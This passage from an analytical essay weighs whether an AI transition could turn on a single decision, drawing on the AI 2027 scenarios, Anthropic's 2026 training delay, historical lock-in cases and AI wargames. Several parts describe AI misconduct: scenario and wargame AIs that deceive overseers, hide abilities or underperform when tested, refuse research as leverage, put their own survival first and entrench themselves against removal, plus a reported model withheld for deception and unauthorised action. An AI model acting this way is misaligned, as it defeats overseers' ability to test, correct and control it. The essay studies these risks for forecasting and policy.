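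Some people think Plan A doesn't go far enough. thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects people working with AIs on alignment to reach wrong answers and go ahead anyway. He thinks the best hope is that Plan A produces enough alarming evidence to make leaders switch to Plan S. This makes the 2035 pause more important, because it is the last long period in which people could examine such evidence and change course.

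Others object that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to accept these drawbacks. thezvi disagrees but accepts that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is unsure who is right and suggests agreeing on triggers in advance, such as unemployment above 25%. If enough of them occurred, both sides would become more open to slowing down. thezvi doubts that governments would keep such a promise, since they have passed many supposed red lines without stopping. A misaligned AI that hid its abilities might also not set off any of the triggers.

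### Choices that people can make again

Recovery is much more likely if people can retry a step that fails. Suppose each of the seven steps after the vote in the slowdown ending has an 85% chance of success, independently of the others. All seven would then succeed only 32% of the time. If people could retry each failed step once, each step's chance of success would rise to 1 − 0.15² = 97.75%, and all seven would succeed about 85% of the time. In the story, though, each retry takes time, and OpenBrain has only a two-month lead.

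The table covers the slowdown ending first and then Plan A.

| Choice | Who makes it | Can they make it again later? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Oversight Committee | Yes, for about two months, with less reliable evidence |
| Limit contact between Agent-4's copies | OpenBrain | Yes, but the copies may already have agreed on a plan |
| Bring in outside researchers | OpenBrain and the committee | Yes, but newcomers need time to become useful |
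| Decide whether Agent-4 is deceptive | Researchers, then the committee | Yes, while Agent-4 remains contained |
| Shut Agent-4 down | OpenBrain and the committee | Yes, until a copy escapes |
| Return to weaker, more transparent systems | OpenBrain and the committee | Yes, while OpenBrain can afford the delay |
| Pool computing power | US President | Partly, since a later president might struggle to break up the project |
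| Settle with China and its AI | Both governments, with AI advisers | Probably not, once superintelligent AIs enforce the settlement |
| Decide whom the superintelligence obeys | Oversight Committee | Only if those in control allow it |
| Agree to slow down in 2029 | US and Chinese governments | Yes, until the race produces AI that people can't control |
| Publish AI research | Governments and companies | They can stop publishing, but can't take back what is public |
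| Put datacentres within a rival's reach | US, China and the host countries | Yes for new datacentres, but moving existing ones would look like preparation to leave the deal |
| Pause near expert level in 2035 | Consortium | Yes, and it can extend the pause while the deal holds |
| Hand authority to AI in 2040 | Consortium governments | Not once people can no longer shut the AIs down |

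## How much a decision to slow down changes

The choices in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are fictional, so nobody can observe their effects. In 2026 some AI companies did slow down, though far less than the characters in either story. Anthropic's delay is the most informative case because forecasters estimated how large its effect would be.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to improve alignment and better protect its model weights from theft before it trained a more capable system. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Dozens of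 technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run models, had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the pause, which Amodei expected to make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. He also said the delay would last longer if security was still not good enough in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and companies can build it safely.

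Outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The company had also told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and it kept releasing models it had already trained, including two in November. The critic still believes that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk. That seems right, though the company is the only source for the delay's exact length.

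### From six weeks to two or three days

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, delaying the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The main assumption is that research and development continues during the delay.

The model forecasts progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and estimates how much of it an AI needs to automate a given kind of work. For coding, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's preferred method, which starts from how much AI already speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the gain doubles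 every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how a six-week postponement can delay later work by only a few days. Suppose the new model would make research 5% faster than the old one does. Anthropic goes without that help for 42 days, so it finishes any later project about two days late. If the new model made research 50% faster, the project would finish 14 days late. If all research stopped for those 42 days, it would finish 42 days late. The delay could also reach 42 days if the postponed model was the first dangerous one, because Anthropic would have no chance to recover the time before reaching it.

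Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier company, with an exception for safety work. Lifland gives median effects on two milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | AI research automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
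|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later |

Two weeks of waiting therefore has a larger effect than six weeks of delayed pretraining. The wait applies to every model, so researchers always work with older tools and each new model takes longer to build. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the second row generous, because the rule would have to cover every small improvement to a model. The uncertainty around all these medians is wide.

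Amodei nevertheless called six weeks substantial, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, because Anthropic could lose its lead over OpenAI through a six-week delay that hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous system.

The effect of the delay also depends on what Anthropic does with the time, which a change of two or three days in the date doesn't capture. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of Agent-2 helps DeepCent get close enough to frighten the Oversight Committee. If six weeks of security work prevented a theft like that, it could lower the probability of catastrophe much more than a few days of waiting would. Nobody has published an estimate of that effect, so it is still unknown how pivotal the delay is.

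### What a lead can pay for

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the September essay in which Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries. If they slow down by more, competitors who haven't slowed will overtake them.

Suppose three developers would reach a dangerous level of AI in June, August and December. If only the leader waits six months, the second developer still gets there in August, so the delay is two months. If the first two both wait six months, nobody gets there before December, and the delay is six months. A longer delay requires all three to wait. The date when dangerous AI first arrives depends on the fastest developer that isn't waiting, so a company acting alone can postpone it by no more than its own lead.

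This assumes that slowing the leader doesn't affect the others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't closely follow American companies. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets, so they have less to copy if the leader slows down.

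If each month of American delay also slows China by *f* months, the United States can delay for *L*/(1 − *f*) months before losing a lead of *L* months. With a six-month lead, it can wait six months if *f* is zero and twelve if *f* is one half. Nobody knows the value of *f*, and it would probably fall if Chinese companies learned to do more of the research themselves.

ChinaTalk adds that cutting computing power sets a company back less than people expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power loses about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2). The article concludes that restrictions on American companies would use up a sizeable part of the US lead over China but probably not all of it, so the United States could regulate without waiting for China.

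Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than even a doubled lead would allow. The disagreement is more about how long it takes to learn to align superintelligence than about the size of the lead. The United States might manage alone if one extra year is enough, but not if it needs ten.

Governments with a lead may also be unwilling to use it to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". Someone who thinks this about a six-month lead would probably think much the same about a twelve-month lead.

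In Kokotajlo's show of hands, people typically expected the leading company to be three months ahead and to give up a third of that lead. This is very weak evidence of what companies would do. The audience wasn't a random sample, people could see each other's hands, and most were guessing about companies they didn't work for, in a situation no company has faced. The two typical answers may also have come from different people.

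Companies' actions so far roughly fit the guess. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it tightened security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by holding back its model Mythos from February to June. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow research, and he was judging his own company's sacrifice. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* notes that OpenAI's safety rules let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

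### How much progress a month holds back

The faster AI advances, the more progress a given delay holds back. On 5 November the research group METR published the best available estimate of that speed, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR says the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A complete six-week stop would therefore hold back about as much progress as a 12-week stop at the old rate, or between 8 and 18 weeks across METR's range. Safety researchers who haven't sped up also have about half as long to prepare for each advance.

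METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. This fits the small effect that Lifland reports, since postponing one large training run does not affect most of that research.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. The index behind the estimate consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in ordinary work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR saw no major bottleneck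 that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If they had, a company can fail to notice that it has passed the point at which it meant to become more careful. The same could happen with a plan to slow down once AI reaches some threshold.

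Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's progress by an amount that *AI 2027* predicted for five months later. All of them think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their new forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it describes what happens if nobody decides to slow down.

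Others are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are starting to treat a possibility as the baseline. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks are misleading. OpenAI's internal figures show that the length of real research tasks its AI can reliably finish grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* would imply. Naam's and METR's estimates could both be right, because Naam uses little data from Anthropic and his estimate covers messy tasks, while METR's covers well-specified ones.

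A fixed delay matters more the sooner AI will automate its own research. Two extra months add a fifth to the time left for preparation if that is ten months away, but only about 3% if it is five years away.

### Steps that companies take together

Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon expressed support, while President Trump refused and Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". On 29 September, however, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which thezvi describes in *AI #188* as "morally binding". The accord allows AI companies to meet and agree on safety standards, and asks them to let independent evaluators work inside their offices.

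According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning at about the same time to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. None of this slows anyone down, since a company could let in evaluators and help write standards while training its next model as fast as before. But the accord may provide things that a joint slowdown would need. For example, an evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm whether a training run really started in January, which Tech Trenches complained no outsider can do.

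Companies would also need an agreed way to measure each other's progress. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and published its own results. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes this but objects that it covers only pretraining and that different companies' scores are hard to compare. In an open letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies also raise the need for such tools. They argue that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the American government to support work on ways to slow down together.

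### Whether structure or coordination explains the small effects

The small effect of Anthropic's delay could mean that competition sets the pace and no decision matters much, a view close to Critch's idea of a process that continues whoever carries out its parts. An episode from the autumn supports this interpretation. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it deceptive and too ready to act without permission. thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released another upgrade. OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol at about the same time, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic had never agreed to the suggestion, but the episode shows how easily restraint can end when it depends on a competitor's next release.

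Alternatively, the effect may be small only because the decision was small and Anthropic made it alone. The AI Futures Project's figures fit this explanation better. The same model estimates an effect of two or three days for one late training run and of months for a rule that covers every new AI model. If competition made all decisions irrelevant, the rule would also have little effect.

Those months depend on everyone who matters following the rule, however, and competition might lead some not to. Amodei accepts this, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignored it could endanger the public. So competition may explain why a joint decision is hard to reach, but that doesn't mean the decision would achieve little.

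One company can also make a difference by influencing others. After Amodei's September essay, Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, and the accord asked the rest of the industry to do the same. It is hard to know how much of this Amodei caused, since Altman and the White House had their own reasons to act after AI agents hacked several organisations that summer. Letting in evaluators is also a small sacrifice compared with giving up months of progress. If several companies kept to a 60-day wait while a competitor was catching up, that would be much stronger evidence for coordination.

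Even that would fall well short of Lifland's recommendation to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. In his modelling, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days has a median effect of two to five months. If he is right that alignment needs many years, the decisive choice would have to go much further than anything companies agreed to in 2026, and governments would have to keep renewing it. It would then be less like the vote on Agent-4 and more like the deal in *AI 2040*, which can fail in any year after the countries sign it.

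## How often past transitions turned on one decision

Unlike the deal in *AI 2040*, some decisions have lasted for generations without anyone renewing them, because they became harder to undo each year. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge set by one British engineer, who kept the distance between rails he knew from horse-drawn coal carts. Political scientists and economists have tried to explain when a choice has such lasting effects, and how to tell it from one that only looks important.

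### Critical junctures

Political scientists who study institutions often describe long stable periods, when laws, habits and interests leave leaders few options, and brief *critical junctures*, when these constraints loosen. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short time when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The period only has to be short compared with how long its effects last. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year.

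A period is critical only for a particular outcome, because a crisis can open a country's party system to change without affecting its courts. That outcome doesn't have to be a change. If leaders seriously considered a new constitution and narrowly decided against it, the period was still critical. Near misses like this are easy to overlook because people tend to look for the origins of changes that happened.

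Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. The power grid that gradually loses its engineers has a tipping point, because a slow cause makes the outcome steadily more likely without giving anyone more freedom to act. People might still prevent the outcome at the last moment. Roughly, the gradual view of AI predicts tipping points and the single-decision view predicts a critical juncture.

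They also suggest a measure of how critical a juncture was:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is how long the juncture lasted, and T₁ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome. A short period scores highly if it made a distant outcome much more likely and left it nearly certain. A decision that raises the probability from 10% to 60% scores 0.33 on the first part of the formula, while one that raises it from 90% to 95% scores only 0.05. Capoccia and Kelemen want historians to notice what they already assume when they argue about which event mattered more, and don't expect them to calculate scores.

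This measure differs from pivotality. In the earlier fork model, a decision to race raised the risk of catastrophe by 20 points, from 50% to 70%, but the decision's pivotality was 50 points. A historian can observe only one of the two branches and has to infer what would have happened on the other.

Capoccia and Kelemen recommend changing as little of the real history as possible and considering only options that the people involved had available and narrowly rejected. They also warn against drawing conclusions about events long after the choice, when too much else would have changed. The vote in *AI 2027* fits the first recommendation well, since four of ten members wanted to slow down. Later events in either ending are harder to defend, because so many other choices come between them and the vote.

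### How an early choice becomes permanent

A choice made during a critical juncture lasts if later events reinforce it. Social scientists call this *path dependence*. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) reserves the term for processes with *increasing returns*, in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive.

The economist Brian Arthur used a model to show how chance can establish a standard in this way. In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between techniques A and B. In Puffert's numerical version in *Path Dependence*, each technique is worth 10 points to people who prefer it and 8 to everyone else, plus one point for every ten people already using it.

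- If A has 45 users and B has 30, a newcomer who prefers B gets 12.5 points from A and 13 from B. She chooses B.
- If A has 55 users and B has 30, she gets 13.5 points from A and still 13 from B. She chooses A, and so does everyone after her.

A technique that leads by more than 20 users therefore wins, and its lead may depend only on which users happened to arrive first. Arthur (1989) points out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that the winner isn't necessarily the better technique, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to dislodge it.

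In a path-dependent process, early events can matter far more than late ones without the first event deciding the outcome. Pierson describes an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red balls is 67%, and if it is black, 33%. Once the urn holds 50 of each, the next draw changes the expected share by only about half a percentage point. But a quarter of the urns that start with a red draw end up mostly black.

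The economist Paul David identified three conditions that make an established system hard to abandon. On railways, for example, wheels have to fit the track, a line is more useful if its neighbours have the same gauge, and both track and trains are expensive to replace. A government that ran all its departments on connected AI systems would probably meet all three.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people often get stuck with a bad choice they could have avoided. Suppose product A starts with a value of 10 points and gains one for every ten users, while product B starts at 4 and gains three. Every newcomer chooses A, although B would be better for everyone once it had more than 30 users. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that B's owner could sell it at a loss to the first users and make the money back later. Shulman makes a similar argument about AI. He expects people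 who see harm coming to use their remaining power to prevent it.

Puffert replies that people usually can't see far enough ahead, and may be locked in before anyone knows which option is better. The best-known dispute is about the QWERTY keyboard. David argued that it won largely because typing schools taught touch-typing on it first. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments favouring a rival keyboard, the Dvorak, were dubious, and cited studies that put the Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most. An ergonomics expert whom Puffert consulted put it at about 10%. QWERTY may well have won by chance, but if that was a mistake, it has done fairly little harm.

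Capoccia and Kelemen object instead that economists' models leave out power. Arthur imagined an island where drivers haven't settled on a side of the road, and small chance events gradually tip them all to the left or the right. But in much of Europe, a few powerful people decided which side to use. An official rule made traffic in Paris keep right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the rule to other countries.

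Structure and choice can both help explain a transition. Economic and political conditions determine when people can make a choice and which options remain. Increasing returns then make that choice one of the conditions that constrain later decisions. To illustrate this, Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

### Five decisions compared

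Hitler's appointment as German chancellor on 30 January 1933 is the closest of these cases to the vote on Agent-4. Capoccia and Kelemen rely on the historian Henry Turner, who studied the month before it and found that the outcome depended on about a dozen people. The army could have kept order and pushed the Nazis aside, much of it was hostile to Hitler, and the party was losing votes. Turner also searched newly available documents for evidence that powerful interests had directed these dozen people, in which case their choices would explain much less. He concluded that they had acted on their own preferences.

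However, the alternative was a military regime. Turner thinks that by January it was too late to return to full democracy, so these people, like the committee in *AI 2027*, had only bad outcomes to choose from. Capoccia's research describes other European democracies of the time that avoided a breakdown, partly because their leaders made key decisions during the crisis. This is good evidence that such crises could end in more than one way.

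Two of the other decisions had large effects that nobody involved expected. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that gauge on a mining tramway. The railway became a model for others in Britain, continental Europe and North America. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert thinks railway history worldwide would have been different if they had won. Many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge but don't think converting is worth the cost.

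The other is Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958. It lets national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official suggested it, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its impact. The procedure brought the court a steady flow of cases. National judges found the court a useful ally, and people who had lost political arguments at home could try again through European law. Each group's use of the procedure made it more valuable to the others, and together they helped turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution.

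The court's most famous rulings probably mattered less. In 1963 and 1964 it decided that people could rely on European law in their national courts, and that European law overrides national law. The later legal system needed both doctrines, but Capoccia and Kelemen argue that the court had a constant interest in expanding its power and plenty of cases it could use to do so, so it might well have made the same rulings a few years later. National courts and governments also did not fully accept the doctrines until 1979. A decision can be necessary for an outcome and still have little pivotality if somebody would soon have made it anyway.

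Earlier choices had largely settled which gauge Britain's railways would use before Parliament passed the Gauge Act of 1846. Isambard Kingdom Brunel had built the Great Western Railway with rails just over 7 feet apart, and passengers had to change trains wherever his lines met Stephenson's narrower ones. A commission recommended the narrower gauge for new lines. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 16 June 1846 records Sir George Clerk telling the House of Commons, on the government's behalf, that a somewhat wider gauge would probably be chosen if all the railways were being built for the first time. But converting the existing broad lines would cost at least £1 million, and the government thought it unfair to make either the companies or the public pay.

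The resulting law, the *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846* (Irish Statute Book), required new passenger lines in Great Britain to use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. It exempted existing lines and any line whose own Act of Parliament specified a different gauge. According to Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn’t standardise Britain’s railway* (2021), the broad gauge kept expanding until Brunel's death in 1859, and workers converted the last of it in May 1892, 46 years after the Act.

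It is hard to say how much Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 changed. North America had six gauges in widespread use, and *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* attributes their replacement by a single standard to growing long-distance traffic and cooperation between railways. This suggests Britain would probably have standardised eventually without the Act. But Australia and Argentina still have three gauges each, and the Act may have kept Britain's problem small enough to fix by stopping the broad gauge from spreading further north.

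| Decision | Who decided | What made the choice possible | What would probably have followed otherwise | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson's gauge, 1820s | One engineer | A new kind of railway with no agreed standard | A wider gauge in much of the world | Yes, but at a higher cost with every new line |
| Gauge Act, 1846 | Parliament | Two incompatible networks had begun to meet | Slower standardisation, perhaps with more broad gauge | Yes, and Parliament could also allow exceptions |
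| Hitler's appointment, 1933 | About a dozen people | Political crisis and a failing democracy | A military regime | Hardly, once the Nazis had consolidated power |
| Article 177, 1950s | Treaty negotiators | Governments were designing new institutions | A weaker European court | Only if every member government agreed |
| European court rulings, 1963–64 | Judges | Article 177 kept bringing them cases | Similar rulings a few years later | Less easily as national courts accepted them |

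Three of the five decisions seem to have changed the outcome a great deal, but only the people involved in the January 1933 decision had much reason to realise it. The two that look most like formal turning points, an Act of Parliament and a pair of landmark rulings, probably changed less. These cases support the idea that single decisions can have enormous effects, but give less support to the idea that such decisions are made through a formal process. If an AI transition follows the same pattern, its most important decision could be an engineer's choice to copy a technical default from an earlier project.

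Some locked-in choices are also easier to reverse than they seem. British railways used small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports that economic historians disagree about how inefficient these were. Van Vleck argued that they suited customers who wanted small deliveries, while Scott found few such customers and estimated that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Many of the wagons belonged to collieries, and the railways would have saved little until most of them had been replaced. After the Second World War, the government nationalised the railways and the collieries, and the small wagons soon disappeared. That one decision undid decades of lock-in because a single owner now had both the costs and the benefits of change. An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development could help in a similar way,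 because neither would have to slow down alone.

### How imagining alternatives affects judgement

All these comparisons depend on claims about what would otherwise have happened. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock contrasts the historians E. H. Carr, who thought such claims a frivolous parlour game, and Robert Fogel, who thought nobody could do without them. Fogel's reason was that saying one event caused another assumes something about what would have happened without it. Fogel seems right, but people may still be bad at estimating how probable the alternatives were.

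Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics make these judgements, looking first at which experts accept "close-call" counterfactuals, in which history nearly went very differently. Experts who believed strongly in a general law of politics and preferred definite explanations were more likely to reject close calls that threatened an outcome they thought they had already explained. For example, someone who is sure that nuclear deterrence works will tend to think the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was never very likely to end in war.

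In their experiments, Tetlock and Lebow encouraged experts to imagine the alternatives in detail. In one, experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending to the missile crisis had been at different points, and how likely a more violent one had been. When they treated all the violent endings as one category, the two estimates added up to roughly 100%, as they should. When they divided that category into more specific endings and judged each separately, violent endings seemed more likely, and the total rose well above 100%.

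Suppose an expert gives a peaceful ending a 70% chance and a violent one 30%. She then considers four ways the crisis could have turned violent, and gives them 15%, 15%, 12% and 8%. These add up to 50%, which together with the 70% for a peaceful ending makes 120%. Her estimates can't all be right, but the arithmetic doesn't show which one is wrong. The original 30% may have been too low because she hadn't thought of some ways a war could start, or the detailed stories may have made unlikely events seem plausible.

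Readers of branching scenarios do much the same thing. Someone who reads a detailed story in which a committee votes to continue, and deception, a false peace and extinction follow, will probably think that ending more likely than before. A detailed account of the slowdown can make recovery seem more likely too. People who read both may well think the future more open, and the vote more important, than if they had considered only the general trends.

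As a simple precaution, readers can estimate the chances of broad outcomes before reading, such as people keeping control or losing it. After reading, they can divide each outcome into more specific ones and adjust the figures so that they still add up to 100%. Writers can help by describing several ways each outcome could happen. A scenario with six routes to takeover and one to recovery will make takeover seem likely even if every route is equally plausible.

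People who distrust stories can make the opposite mistake. Someone convinced that competition determines everything will see any fork as an accident that made no difference, much as the experts with strong theories saw close calls. A sceptic's confidence that no single choice matters is therefore weak evidence too. Lebow (2009) argues that counterfactuals are valuable because they expose such deeply held assumptions to questioning. This is a good reason to write branching scenarios, even if readers shouldn't use them to estimate probabilities.

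### How far the analogies reach

Five cases can't show how often transitions depend on one decision. Scholars chose to write about them because something interesting happened, and hardly anyone studies the thousands of meetings that changed nothing. Dramatic near misses are also overrepresented compared with quiet ones. A fair estimate would need a list of transitions drawn up before anyone knew which ones involved a decisive choice, and nobody has made such a list for technologies comparable to AI.

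The concepts are also loosely defined, which makes cases hard to count. Page (2006) observes in *Path Dependence* that the term now covers almost any process in which someone can find increasing returns. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* argues that research on critical junctures lacks a theory of causation, so it is hard to know what calling an event critical means. Even historians who agree on every fact about January 1933 could differ on whether to count it.

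History also contains no case of the most important outcome, a disaster that people never escape, because such a disaster would leave no historians to describe it. The Nazi regime lasted twelve years and then lost a war to countries it didn't control. An AI takeover might leave no such countries, so past recoveries are a poor guide to whether people could recover from one.

The speed of AI could make single decisions more important than they were in these cases. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that the longer a critical juncture lasts, the more likely it is that old or new constraints will limit what leaders can do. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months, parliaments, courts and protest movements would have little time to impose such limits, and a small group might have unusual freedom to act. A technology that spreads in months could also become locked in within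 months, because lock-in in Arthur's model depends on how many people have adopted a technique rather than on how much time has passed.

The broad gauge also could not act to prevent its replacement, so Britain could take 46 years to get rid of it. A misaligned AI, however, could use even a short delay to make itself harder to remove, as Agent-5 does after the committee's vote.

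## What simulation games and expert surveys show

Researchers can replay a simulation game repeatedly with one decision changed, which historians can't do with an event like Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933. Games could therefore, in principle, measure how much one decision affects the outcome. Researchers have run dozens of games about advanced AI, but mostly to prepare officials or collect ideas, which limits what the results can show about single decisions.

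### Games about an AI race

In the board game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and AI companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours and usually has four teams.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change a game's direction. Good endings almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

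Most of these are pressures that recurred from game to game. If a good ending usually needs several competitors to cooperate, one team can't secure it with one clever move. The crises suggest that individual events mattered too. But the lessons come from facilitators' experience, and games in which a treaty collapsed are probably easier to remember than games in which little happened. It would help to know how many of the 43 games ended well, and how many of those depended on a single agreement.

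Hundreds of people have taken part in the AI Futures Project's exercises, which also informed *AI 2027*. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one with about a dozen players, whose roles included the American president, a chief of staff and one man representing everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace *AI 2027* predicts. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The dice produced an AI that would put its own survival before humanity's good, though it wasn't evil.

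The group doesn't seem to have published a count of how its games ended, but players have described some of them. In one, the American AI refused to do any more research until people it trusted were running the AI companies. In another, the Western AI was aligned but deliberately underperformed whenever its owners tested it, because it wanted a smooth transition. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. In *AI 2027*, the researchers rightly treat similar underperformance by Agent-4 as a warning sign, but the game shows that an AI could have other reasons for it.

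One participant played two versions of the game, which allow a rough comparison. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the designers expect the real one to be. It led an international pause, and humans won easily. In the second, China had the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and less influence abroad, so it had little to offer an American side that was ahead and didn't want a deal. Even in the first game, partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

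This comparison rests on one game of each kind, and Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Still, the results suggest that a determined effort to seek a pause may be highly pivotal if Washington makes it but achieve little if Beijing does.

### Games about a crisis

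*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Fifty people took part, 11 to 14 at a time, and 17 of them were current or former American government officials. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials that advises the president.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

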